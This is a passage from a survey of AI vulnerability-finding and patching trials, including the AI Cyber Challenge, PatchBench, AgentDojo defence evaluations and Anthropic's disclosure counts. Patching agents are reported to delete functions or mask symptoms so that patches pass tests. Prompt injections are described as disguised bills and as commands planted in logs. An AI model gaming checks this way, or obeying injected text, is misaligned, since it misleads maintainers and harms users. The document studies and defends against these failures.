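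Critics object that such a proof applies only to the model, and that nobody can describe people, economies or living things accurately enough for the result to hold in the real world. For example, the code-reviewing agent's effect on a project depends partly on whether a maintainer believes its comments, and no one has a reliable mathematical model of that.

Software itself is a much better candidate for proof, because a programming language can have an exact mathematical meaning. A verifier can determine whether the source code of the copying loop ever writes outside its 64 bytes. The compiler could still introduce an error when it translates that code for the processor, but engineers have also verified compilers, including CompCert, which Guo and colleagues cite.

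## Controlled trials of AI systems that find and repair flaws

Few programs come with a machine-checked proof, so most software depends on people finding its flaws and patching them one at a time. DARPA has run two contests to test whether computers can do this work alone. The competing programs are called cyber reasoning systems.

In the first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, the systems analysed, attacked and patched simplified programs on DECREE, an artificial operating system. They had only the compiled programs and relied on methods such as fuzzing and symbolic execution. In the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, the systems worked on the source code of real open-source projects, and the teams could use commercial language models. Each system worked separately on challenges that the organisers had prepared, and the systems no longer attacked each other.

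Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the second contest's final using the finalists' code, the organisers' records and discussions with all the teams. Many of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which won, and others come from the organisers and two other finalist teams, so the study is well informed but not independent.

### The final of the AI Cyber Challenge

Seven of 42 teams reached the final, whose results came out in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

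The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, in imitation of past flaws, so that the answers would not be in a model's training data.

In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and a system had 12 hours to respond. In the other 32, it had six hours and had to check only a recent change, much as a maintainer might check a proposed edit. Up to eight challenges could be open at once.

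Every scored challenge came with at least one test harness, a small program that passes input to one part of a project. A harness for the faulty copying loop, for example, would take the bytes the fuzzer produced and submit them as a user's name. The organisers also supplied build settings that add sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. Without a sanitizer, the loop's one stray byte might have no visible effect.

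### How the systems combined fuzzing with models

A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random and keeps any that reach new parts of the code. It would soon produce a 65-character name. It does badly when the program first unpacks compressed data or checks the input against a strict format, because the program then rejects nearly every randomly changed input.

Six of the seven teams used models to get past such barriers. Their models read the harness and the source code and usually wrote short Python scripts that generated inputs in the right format. The fuzzer then mutated those inputs as usual.

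Five teams also had models directly write inputs to trigger flaws. In most of these systems, a model and conventional analysis tools first listed suspicious places in the code. An agent then tried to trigger each one, sometimes using a debugger. Three teams split this job between one agent that looked for an input that reached the suspicious code and another that turned that input into one that caused a crash. Failed attempts went to the fuzzer, which could sometimes change an input that had almost worked into a working proof of concept.

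To see what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same challenges three times, for up to six hours per harness. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs have to satisfy more rules about their meaning. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, 15 of them in challenges about a recent code change, where a model could read the change and reason about what it might break. Zhang and colleagues give the models most of the credit, but they did not rerun the systems with parts removed, which would have been a more direct test.

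Once a system had a crash, its patching part ran a loop:

1. In some systems, an agent first worked out the cause of the crash.
2. A model wrote a patch.
3. Ordinary code rebuilt the project, reran the proof of concept and, in six of the seven systems, ran the project's own tests.
4. If any step failed, the model received the error and tried again.
5. If the patch passed, the system compared it with its earlier patches and submitted it if it was new.

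Team Atlanta used eight different patching agents, so that one could succeed where another failed. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose among them. The system accepted the first patch that passed the checks, which favoured fast, careless agents. During development, some agents quickly "repaired" a flaw by deleting the function that contained it, and the patch passed if the project had few tests. The team therefore ran the more reliable agents first.

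The fifth step is hard because one flaw can produce hundreds of different crashes. Team Atlanta's system tested each new crash against the patches it already had. If a patch stopped the crash, the system attributed the crash to the flaw that patch was meant to fix. This works well when the patch is correct, but a patch that disables a whole feature will also stop crashes unrelated to the original flaw.

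### Scoring and the accuracy multiplier

The organisers tried to set points according to how much work a submission would save a developer. A proof of concept earned one to two points, a patch three to six, and a correct verdict on a static-analysis warning up to one. Systems could also link related submissions in a "bundle", such as a patch and the flaw it repaired, which could earn up to seven points or lose as many if the link was wrong. Most submissions earned fewer points the later they were made, falling to half the full value at the last minute.

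The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by a number that depended on the system's accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, an accuracy of 90% cost almost nothing, 50% cost 6% of the points and 40% cost 13%. If *r* is the fraction of submissions that were correct, these figures fit the formula:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

The multiplier is 0.9999 for *r* = 0.9, 0.9375 for *r* = 0.5 and 0.8704 for *r* = 0.4. The formula also matches a real score. According to the score table in *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, the last-placed team, Lacrosse, earned 10.73 points before the multiplier with an accuracy of 42.86%. Its multiplier was therefore 1 − 0.5714⁴, or 0.8934, and 10.73 × 0.8934 = 9.59, Lacrosse's final score. This check does not work for a team that was active on many challenges, because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately.

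Because of the fourth power, this rule penalises occasional errors very lightly. Suppose a system has made four correct submissions on a challenge, worth 20 points in all, and could also submit a doubtful patch worth five points. If the patch is wrong, accuracy falls to 80% but the total falls only to 19.97. Submitting the patch therefore raises the expected score whenever it has more than about a 0.6% chance of being right. A maintainer who has to read each patch would want that chance to be much higher.

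### Results of the final

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than second-placed Trail of Bits, which scored 219.4. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for each team, excluding duplicate submissions.

| Team | Final score | Correct proofs of concept | Patches judged | Patches correct | Money spent (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 37 | 84% | 103,300 |
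| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 24 | 79% | 39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 63 | 32% | 31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 60 | 23% | 75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | 57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 4 | 75% | 39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 7,800 |

The scores are a poor measure of the quality of each team's methods. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to whether their systems kept running. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits' system stopped making progress after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth.

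The most likely cause of both failures was a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, roughly a terabyte in total, enough to fill a machine's disk. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winner's system failed without warning on every challenge from one Java project. Some of these explanations are hypotheses, because the teams did not send the organisers complete records of their systems' activity.

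About 43 of Theori's 63 patches were wrong, as were 46 of Fuzzing Brain's 60. Most of the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. Although the multiplier was a lenient penalty, Theori lost 16.3 points to it and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have come second without it.

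Zhang and colleagues also tested two simple patching agents under laboratory conditions. One was Claude Code, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a small agent from the winner's collection. Each received a proof of concept and a crash report for every planted flaw and had three attempts. Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws, and MultiRetrieval patched 31. A system that only ran ordinary fuzzers and one of these agents, but ran them reliably for the whole week, would have finished in the top three.

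### Patches that pass the tests without fixing the flaw

To get those counts of correct patches, two experts examined every patch that had compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

Many of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might add a fixed limit on repetitions and leave the cause in place. Others blocked one route to a flaw but not the rest. Some changed what the program did, such as a patch to an image library that produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A few added new bugs, such as a memory leak caused by removing a line that released memory.

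The copying loop could be badly repaired in the same way. An agent might notice that a 65-character name caused the crash and add a check that rejects names of exactly 65 characters. The proof of concept would then no longer cause a crash, and ordinary tests with short names would pass, but a 66-character name would still write outside the reserved memory.

The better contest systems made fewer such mistakes. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Accurate systems generally tested a patch against several proofs of concept, fuzzed the patched program, had a model criticise the patch, or combined these checks. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and had no wrong patches, but it submitted only 11. A strict filter may have removed good patches along with the bad ones.

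These percentages are not a fair comparison of the agents and the contest systems, because the laboratory agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a similarly old model, and the contest systems could choose which patches to submit. The work needed to check patches is perhaps the more lasting result. Claude Code's model fees for the whole experiment came to $119.53, while checking its patches by hand took a person-week. This fits Pesoli and colleagues' argument that defenders should look for savings in validation rather than generation.

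### Agents that attack and defend at the same time

Balassone and colleagues tested whether a defender could repair a running service while somebody was attacking it, which the AI Cyber Challenge did not test. They ran 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines. Each team ran one agent to attack the other's machine and another to defend its own, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The platform deducted points if a team's services stopped working.

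The matches produced 46 results for attack and 46 for defence:

| Outcome | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Under the loosest definition of success, defenders did significantly better than attackers (*p* = 0.019), but the difference disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running. Defenders often made services unavailable by changing things that were not vulnerable, such as remote login settings.

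The data are too limited to show near parity between attackers and defenders, or to count against the claim that AI favours attackers. Balassone and colleagues, two of whom work for the company that makes the agent software, draw both conclusions. When services had to stay up, the attackers' rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than the defenders', but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13.6 points lower to 22.3 points higher, which includes a substantial advantage for either side. The 46 trials were also not fully independent, because both teams in a match had the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, the two defenders either both patched something or both failed.

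The comparison between defenders and attackers is also hard to interpret. Defenders started with full control of their machine, while attackers had only a network address and 15 minutes. Patching one flaw counted as a success even if others remained. The strictest measure gave defenders credit when the attacker was merely incompetent, and people sometimes had to step in to redirect the agents. The drop from 25 successes to 11 is more informative than any comparison with the attackers, because both figures come from the same defenders on the same machines.

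### Finding, exploiting and patching in 2026 benchmarks

Benchmarks can test far more flaws than a contest, and models have improved so quickly that scores from early 2026 are already misleading. In February, Zhuo and colleagues listed the best results to date, in which agents produced a working proof of concept for 28.9% of the tasks in CyberGym, a collection of real flaws, and patched 22.3% of those in SEC-bench, another collection. The security company TrendAI has since reported CyberGym scores of 97% for its own system, 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol now passes 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench.

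*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines the stages into one task. An agent receives a project that contains a known flaw, but no hint about where it is. It must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and produce a patch that stops the crash and passes the project's tests. The benchmark has 920 real flaws from 139 projects. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and, unless the table states otherwise, 10 dollars.

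| Model | Found, triggered and patched a flaw | Patched a flaw when given the crash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without the cost limit | 62.6% | 85.8% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so scores today are probably higher. Finding and triggering a flaw was harder than patching it, and 97% of the GPT-5.4 runs that triggered a crash ended with a patch that passed. In about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's full successes, the patch did not stop the crash from the known flaw, so the agent had usually found and repaired a different one. Those repairs are useful, but a maintainer worried about one particular flaw could not rely on the agent to fix it.

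"Exploiting" in this benchmark means only making the program crash. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers the next step with 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a real vulnerability into a working attack. No benchmark described here follows the same flaw from discovery through a working attack to a correct patch.

The high patching scores also depend on weak tests. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt the SEC-bench scores. About a quarter of the agents' patches were so similar to the developers' that the models had probably memorised the originals. Agents also tended to edit whichever function appeared in the crash report, even when the mistake was elsewhere.

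One example comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler is supposed to pack a function's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more, but a wrong number in its code sometimes made it skip this step. The part that runs the program then tried to use a list that did not exist, and crashed. The developers corrected the number, whereas an agent added a check at the point of the crash. The agent's check stopped the reported crash, but other functions could still fail in the same way, and some inputs now gave wrong answers without crashing.

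PatchBench is designed to expose this kind of patch. Each of its 213 tasks has a correct repair outside the functions named in the crash report. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of each project and rewrote the surrounding code so a memorised patch would no longer fit. They then tested each agent's patch on many related crashing inputs, ran the project's tests, and compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version.

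The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but truly solved only 59.2%. Across all 11 agents, the averages were 83.1% and 45.3%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the spending limit from 5 to 25 dollars per task increased the best agent's solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause is far from the crash, so 59.2% probably underestimates how often the best agent would solve flaws in general.

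The three highest-placed systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than the best general-purpose coding agents. With the same GPT-5.6 Sol model, Trail of Bits' system solved 42.7% and Theori's 29.6%. Team Atlanta's solved 48.4%, using two models and a larger budget. Shen and colleagues blame part of Team Atlanta's shortfall on fixed procedures, such as allowing one of its agents to change only one function. These procedures made up for the weak planning of earlier models but now limit better ones. Trail of Bits' system often failed to find the relevant code and so produced no patch, while Theori's sometimes ended a run early, for example when a patch could not be applied.

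Even PatchBench misses some bad patches. Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed and found that about 7% of those from Codex and from Team Atlanta's system left part of the cause in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, a 2026 study of patching agents, found no reliable ground truth for a flaw's root cause, which makes such patches hard to catch automatically.

### Differences from real maintenance

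PatchBench's strongest check compares each patched program with a version that people have already repaired correctly. A maintainer facing a new flaw has no such version. The next best option is to compare the patched program with the faulty one, but a correct patch can then look wrong if it is meant to change the program's behaviour.

Planted flaws also make the search easier because a system can usually assume that there is something to find. The final had 30 planted flaws in its 32 challenges about recent changes. Suppose that in a real project only one change in 1,000 introduces a vulnerability, and that a tool wrongly reports 2% of harmless changes. The maintainer would receive about 20 false reports for every real one. Requiring a working proof of concept removes most of these, but three of the finalists also submitted patches for suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger.

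Some evidence suggests that the systems can also handle flaws that nobody planted. The finalists found 25 such vulnerabilities in 10 projects and patched 12 of them. One of Team Atlanta's patches, for the document library PDFBox, was identical to the one that the project's maintainer adopted. But these projects also had harnesses, and the fuzzers could explore only the code that the harnesses reached.

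Writing a harness takes skill. The organisers prepared five challenges without harnesses but left them out of the scoring. Crashes and sanitizers also reveal only some kinds of flaw. The final included a few others, such as programs that could be tricked into opening the wrong file, but CyberGym-E2E and PatchBench consist entirely of flaws that a sanitizer can detect. A website that shows one customer another customer's bills may run without a crash or a memory error, and an agent would need to know the site's rules to recognise the mistake.

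The trials were also too short to show what happens to a patch after a project accepts it. A maintainer has to understand the new code, keep it working through later changes and sometimes adapt it for older versions that customers still use. In the final, no maintainer could ask a system to explain a patch or to write it in the project's usual style, and no opponent studied the patches for a way around them, as an attacker would after a real release.

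## Controlled tests of how much protection and usefulness secure designs keep

Researchers test separately whether hostile text in a bug report could make an agent act against its owner, because a good patching score does not measure this. They also measure how much work the agent still completes once its design guards against such text. Most of them use the *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

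### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and the chat program Slack. Its tools are ordinary functions that read and change stored data, so a payment only alters a balance in the simulation. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. An attacker might want the agent to send as much of the user's money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in an email or a file.

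Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same setting. The bank setting has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which makes 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases in total. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900.

After each run, small programs inspect the stored data to see whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because text that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The two main scores are the share of user tasks completed, usually measured without any attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Neither score means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request would score zero on both.

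### CaMeL, Fides and ROPE beside ordinary agents

In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026), a model that reads only trusted material, mainly the user's request, decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument, such as a payee. Ordinary code then blocks any payment whose payee does not appear in one of those sources. ROPE lets the agent change its plan as it works, unlike CaMeL, which runs a program written in advance.

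*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and ROPE with the same models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. Its attack figures in the table below come from attack text that another model had revised to get past each defence. Fides, which labels data and hides untrusted text from the main model, was tested by its designers on all 97 tasks with a fixed attack. They report completion rates separately for each setting, so the table gives an average weighted by the number of tasks.

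| Design | Model | User tasks | Completed without the design | Completed with it | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini | 57 | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.4 mini | 57 | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| ROPE | GPT-4o mini | 57 | 66.7% | 59.6% | 52.4% | 4.4% |
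| ROPE | GPT-5.4 mini | 57 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Fides | GPT-4o | 97 | 82% | 52% | 152 cases | 0 cases |

CaMeL lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion rate by about 30 percentage points to prevent attacks that rarely worked anyway. That trade-off is not worthwhile unless real attacks are stronger than the tested ones or a single success would be disastrous. ROPE looks like the better compromise, but four of its five designers also ran the AutoDojo tests.

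The designs also need more computation. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. They found no headline figure for the overhead of Fides, whose queries to an isolated model add time and tokens. ROPE adds one model call per task, and its checks need no model.

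### Tasks that the designs cannot finish

With GPT-5.4 mini, CaMeL completed 70% of the travel tasks, the same share as the undefended agent. It completed 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, while the undefended agent completed 62.5% and 95.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. The share of data-dependent tasks, in which the agent must read outside text before choosing its next step, helps explain the difference between travel and the other two. Fides's designers counted only a tenth of the travel tasks as data-dependent, a much smaller share than in banking and Slack.

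The AutoDojo tests left out AgentDojo's office tasks because the documents were so long that agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Few office tasks are data-dependent, so the omission probably makes CaMeL look worse. CaMeL's published score on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, is 77%, compared with 84% for the undefended agent.

Fides fails some tasks by design, such as when its policy stops the agent from obeying instructions in an untrusted file. It fails others because the model makes mistakes, and better models help only with these. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of variables or made needless calls that tightened the restrictions. Switching to OpenAI's o1 raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The agent completed a few tasks by luck. One task asks it to change the user's password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. Fides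 hid the transaction's description, but the agent noticed a large amount and changed the password anyway.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes designs that plan ahead look better than they are, because by its count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. Fides's designers used a different definition and counted about 20 tasks that depend on outside text. The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life that take about seven steps each, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Every task includes a genuine third-party instruction the agent must follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

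CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack on it succeeded. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53%, and attacks on it succeeded in 38% of cases. DRIFT and Progent, two designs that can adjust their restrictions during a task, completed 30% and 7% respectively with GPT-4o.

CaMeL's score of zero is probably partly due to the test's instructions. CaMeL can ask the user to approve a blocked step, but Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation. CaMeL also needs policies written for each new setting, so the AutoDojo researchers did not run it on AgentDyn.

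ROPE did better on AgentDyn. Its designers report that, with GPT-4o mini, it completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and that 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The AutoDojo paper reports that ROPE completed 43.3% of tasks and that 2.9% of adapted attacks succeeded. Since the two completion rates for ROPE differ by 6.6 points, differences of a few points between designs mean little.

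### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed attack predates the defence it tests, so a defence can score well by recognising the style of that one text. A model may also have learned to ignore the attack in training, as Li and colleagues suspect of newer models. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add new attacks.

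In the AutoDojo tests, a second model wrote an injection and revised it over six rounds, given only how often each version had succeeded. The PIGuard filter had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The rate was 54% when the user had let outside text decide what action to take. One adapted injection looked like an ordinary bill that named the attacker's account as the payee. It contained no explicit command, so a filter trained to find commands removed nothing. CaMeL's results hardly changed, because its policies check where a payee came from, regardless of how the text is worded.

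Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the agent-security company LaunchSafe, ran a smaller adaptive test of Progent in June 2026. In Progent, a model writes rules about the tools an agent may use, and ordinary code enforces them. The model can loosen the rules during a task, so the adapted attack tried to make a harmful action look like a normal part of the task.

Fixed attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in an average of 25.8% of cases across banking, Slack and office tasks. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded in 2.6%. But with Progent, the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

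Progent's protection held, but the test was weak. It tried only one kind of adapted attack, on an agent running a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action also made the text less persuasive to the agent. A real attacker could use whichever text works better in each setting, which would raise the average to about 4.8%.

Defences that rely on prompting, training or filtering have done much worse. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

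Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. In tests on coding agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some targets resisted repeated attacks. Even so, a 63% risk is far too high for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

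### Why a zero attack rate is not a proof

None of the attacks in Narisetty and colleagues' office tasks succeeded, with or without Progent. The small model read the injected text, ignored it and answered the user's question. The zero success rate with Progent is therefore no evidence that Progent works, which we know only because the attacks were also tested without it.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) reports that its design detected 100% of attacks with no false alarms. The design signs every instruction cryptographically and ensures that instructions derived from an earlier one can never gain permissions. The evaluation covers six categories of attack and lists one representative attack for each. The full details would come in appendices after the paper's acceptance.

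If the result rests on those six attacks, the defence could still miss many others. A defence that misses a third of all attacks would stop six random ones about 9% of the time, and the designers chose these six rather than sampling them at random. None resembles the false address in the forged email from Bob, where the agent uses a permitted tool for a permitted purpose. The defence against reworded requests relies on a score that can come from a language model, so the cryptography does not guarantee that defence. Rajagopalan and Rao also accept that their theorems cannot prove a policy complete or correct.

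*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks in two scenarios, one about bank transfers and one about data theft. In this design, a solver checks each action against fixed rules before the agent can carry it out. The guarantee assumes that every action reaches the solver and that nobody can alter the rules. Two scenarios can illustrate the guarantee, but they provide little evidence that a real system would meet these assumptions.

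### Tests on code, bug reports and logs

Few tests run secure designs on the kind of material that defensive agents read. AgentDyn's set of 20 GitHub tasks comes closest. With GPT-4o mini, the undefended agent completed 65% of the tasks, and adapted attacks succeeded in 42.8% of 180 cases. With ROPE, it completed 60%, and no adapted attack succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE again stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35% to 20%. The tasks involve managing repositories, so they do not show how ROPE would affect an agent that looks for flaws or writes patches.

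*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested ordinary agents on such material. It planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs and similar records, then asked eight models to investigate and fix problems. Outsiders can easily get text into a log, because programs often record the input that caused an error. The models issued the attacker's exact command in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none.

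Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of zero came from 160 runs, and Shah calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. That limit may be too low, because the runs were 32 attacks repeated five times each. If the repeats always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 32 trials, and the limit would be about 11%. The score also counted only exact copies of the attacker's command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attacked runs and in none of the 50 runs on harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it.

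Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything cut the rate of exact copies to under 2% for all of them except Llama, which still obeyed in 30% of runs. Removing the tools that make changes would be safer, since it would not depend on the model's obedience. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) compared simple defences for an assistant that classifies and summarises security logs and suggests remedies. These defences included cleaning the log fields and restricting the form of the answer.

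Restricting an AI code reviewer's tools cannot stop hostile text from distorting its verdict. Each of the roughly 1,000 proposed code changes in *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) reverses a real security fix and comes with a misleading explanation. The eight review agents tested were susceptible to these explanations.

Repair agents can be fooled in a similar way. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 followed hostile repair requests and added malicious code in 85.4% of 206 cases, in repairs that still passed their tests. The researchers chose cases that had already fooled three other models, so the rate for hostile requests in general is probably lower.

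### Comparing the test results with the theorems

CaMeL's guarantee implies that injected text cannot add a tool call to the program or get a forbidden argument past a policy. The banking and Slack results agree with this, since no attack there succeeded against CaMeL with any of five models, whether the injected text was fixed or adapted. The Fides test isolates the effect of the policies more directly. In that test, 21 attacks succeeded with the policy checks off and none succeeded with them on.

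That last zero depends on a judgement by Fides's designers. AgentDojo scored three attacks as successful, but the designers inspected them and decided that they were not real injections. Their reasons included that the policy had blocked an attack, that it deliberately allowed an action, and that an attack had changed the text of an answer. Such a change might still harm a user who acted on the answer.

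The same distinction may explain CaMeL's failures with GPT-5.4 mini. All seven successful attacks were on the travel tasks, where an attacker can gain just by changing which hotel the agent recommends. CaMeL's guarantee explicitly excludes harm that consists only of misleading text. Its designers also showed that data can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker triggers an error, which the guarantee doesn't cover either.

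ROPE's proof covers only the arguments its rules restrict to trusted sources. With GPT-4o mini, 11.4% of the adapted attacks in Slack succeeded, most likely because a rule was too permissive or left an argument unguarded. The proof also assumes that the mail system authenticates senders correctly. If a mail server failed to detect the forged email from Bob, ROPE could accept the attacker's address as coming from a source the user had named.

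The guarantees of CaMeL and ROPE hold only if the user's request can be trusted. Neither applies if a team gives a repair agent a bug report written by an attacker as its task. The team could treat the report as untrusted data instead, but that could stop the agent from following the steps that reproduce the flaw.

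## Field records of flaws found, fixes shipped and fixes installed

Controlled trials stop once an agent has written a patch or resisted an attack. In real software, a maintainer still has to accept the patch and users have to install it. Anthropic publishes the fullest record of this process. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source projects for flaws, and it publishes counts of the results on its public disclosure dashboard.

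### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

A finding starts as a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model reports. Then either one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, or Anthropic sends the finding to them without this check. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings. Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for 2 November 2026:

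| Stage | Findings | Share that had not got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 83.2% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 | 5.8% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 69.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 | |
| All reports | 5,087 | 86.6% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 28.5% of reports |
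| Patched | 629 | 87.6% of reports |

About 28,400 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported to maintainers. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. More than 4,000 confirmed findings had not reached maintainers either. Some never will, because confirmed findings, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them, can include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic says many others are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

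The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but this rate may not hold for the rest. The sample was not random, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look severe.

Some of the published findings closely resemble the faulty copying loop. NSS, a cryptography library, had room for 22 optional extensions to a secure connection when there could be 23, so the 23rd overwrote the memory next to it. Most of the findings with a published CVE record, an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, are memory errors.

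The counts were much smaller in the spring. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) quoted the page as of 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. Coopersmith also noted that "disclosed" on this page means reported to maintainers, not made public.

Between May and November, the share of reports with a known patch rose from 6.1% to 12.4%, but the number without one also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every new patch it learned of. Over the same period, its models added almost 15,000 candidates, more than four times the number of new reports.

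### Why 12% is not a final repair rate

Many of the reports were still recent. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and a report from October was only a few weeks into that period by 2 November. A fair way to measure the repair rate would be to follow reports of the same age and count how many had a patch after, say, 90 days. The dashboard's totals don't allow this, but they do set a rough upper limit for the older reports. Every report in the May total was more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, fewer than 40% of them would have had a known patch. The age of the reports therefore explains only part of the gap.

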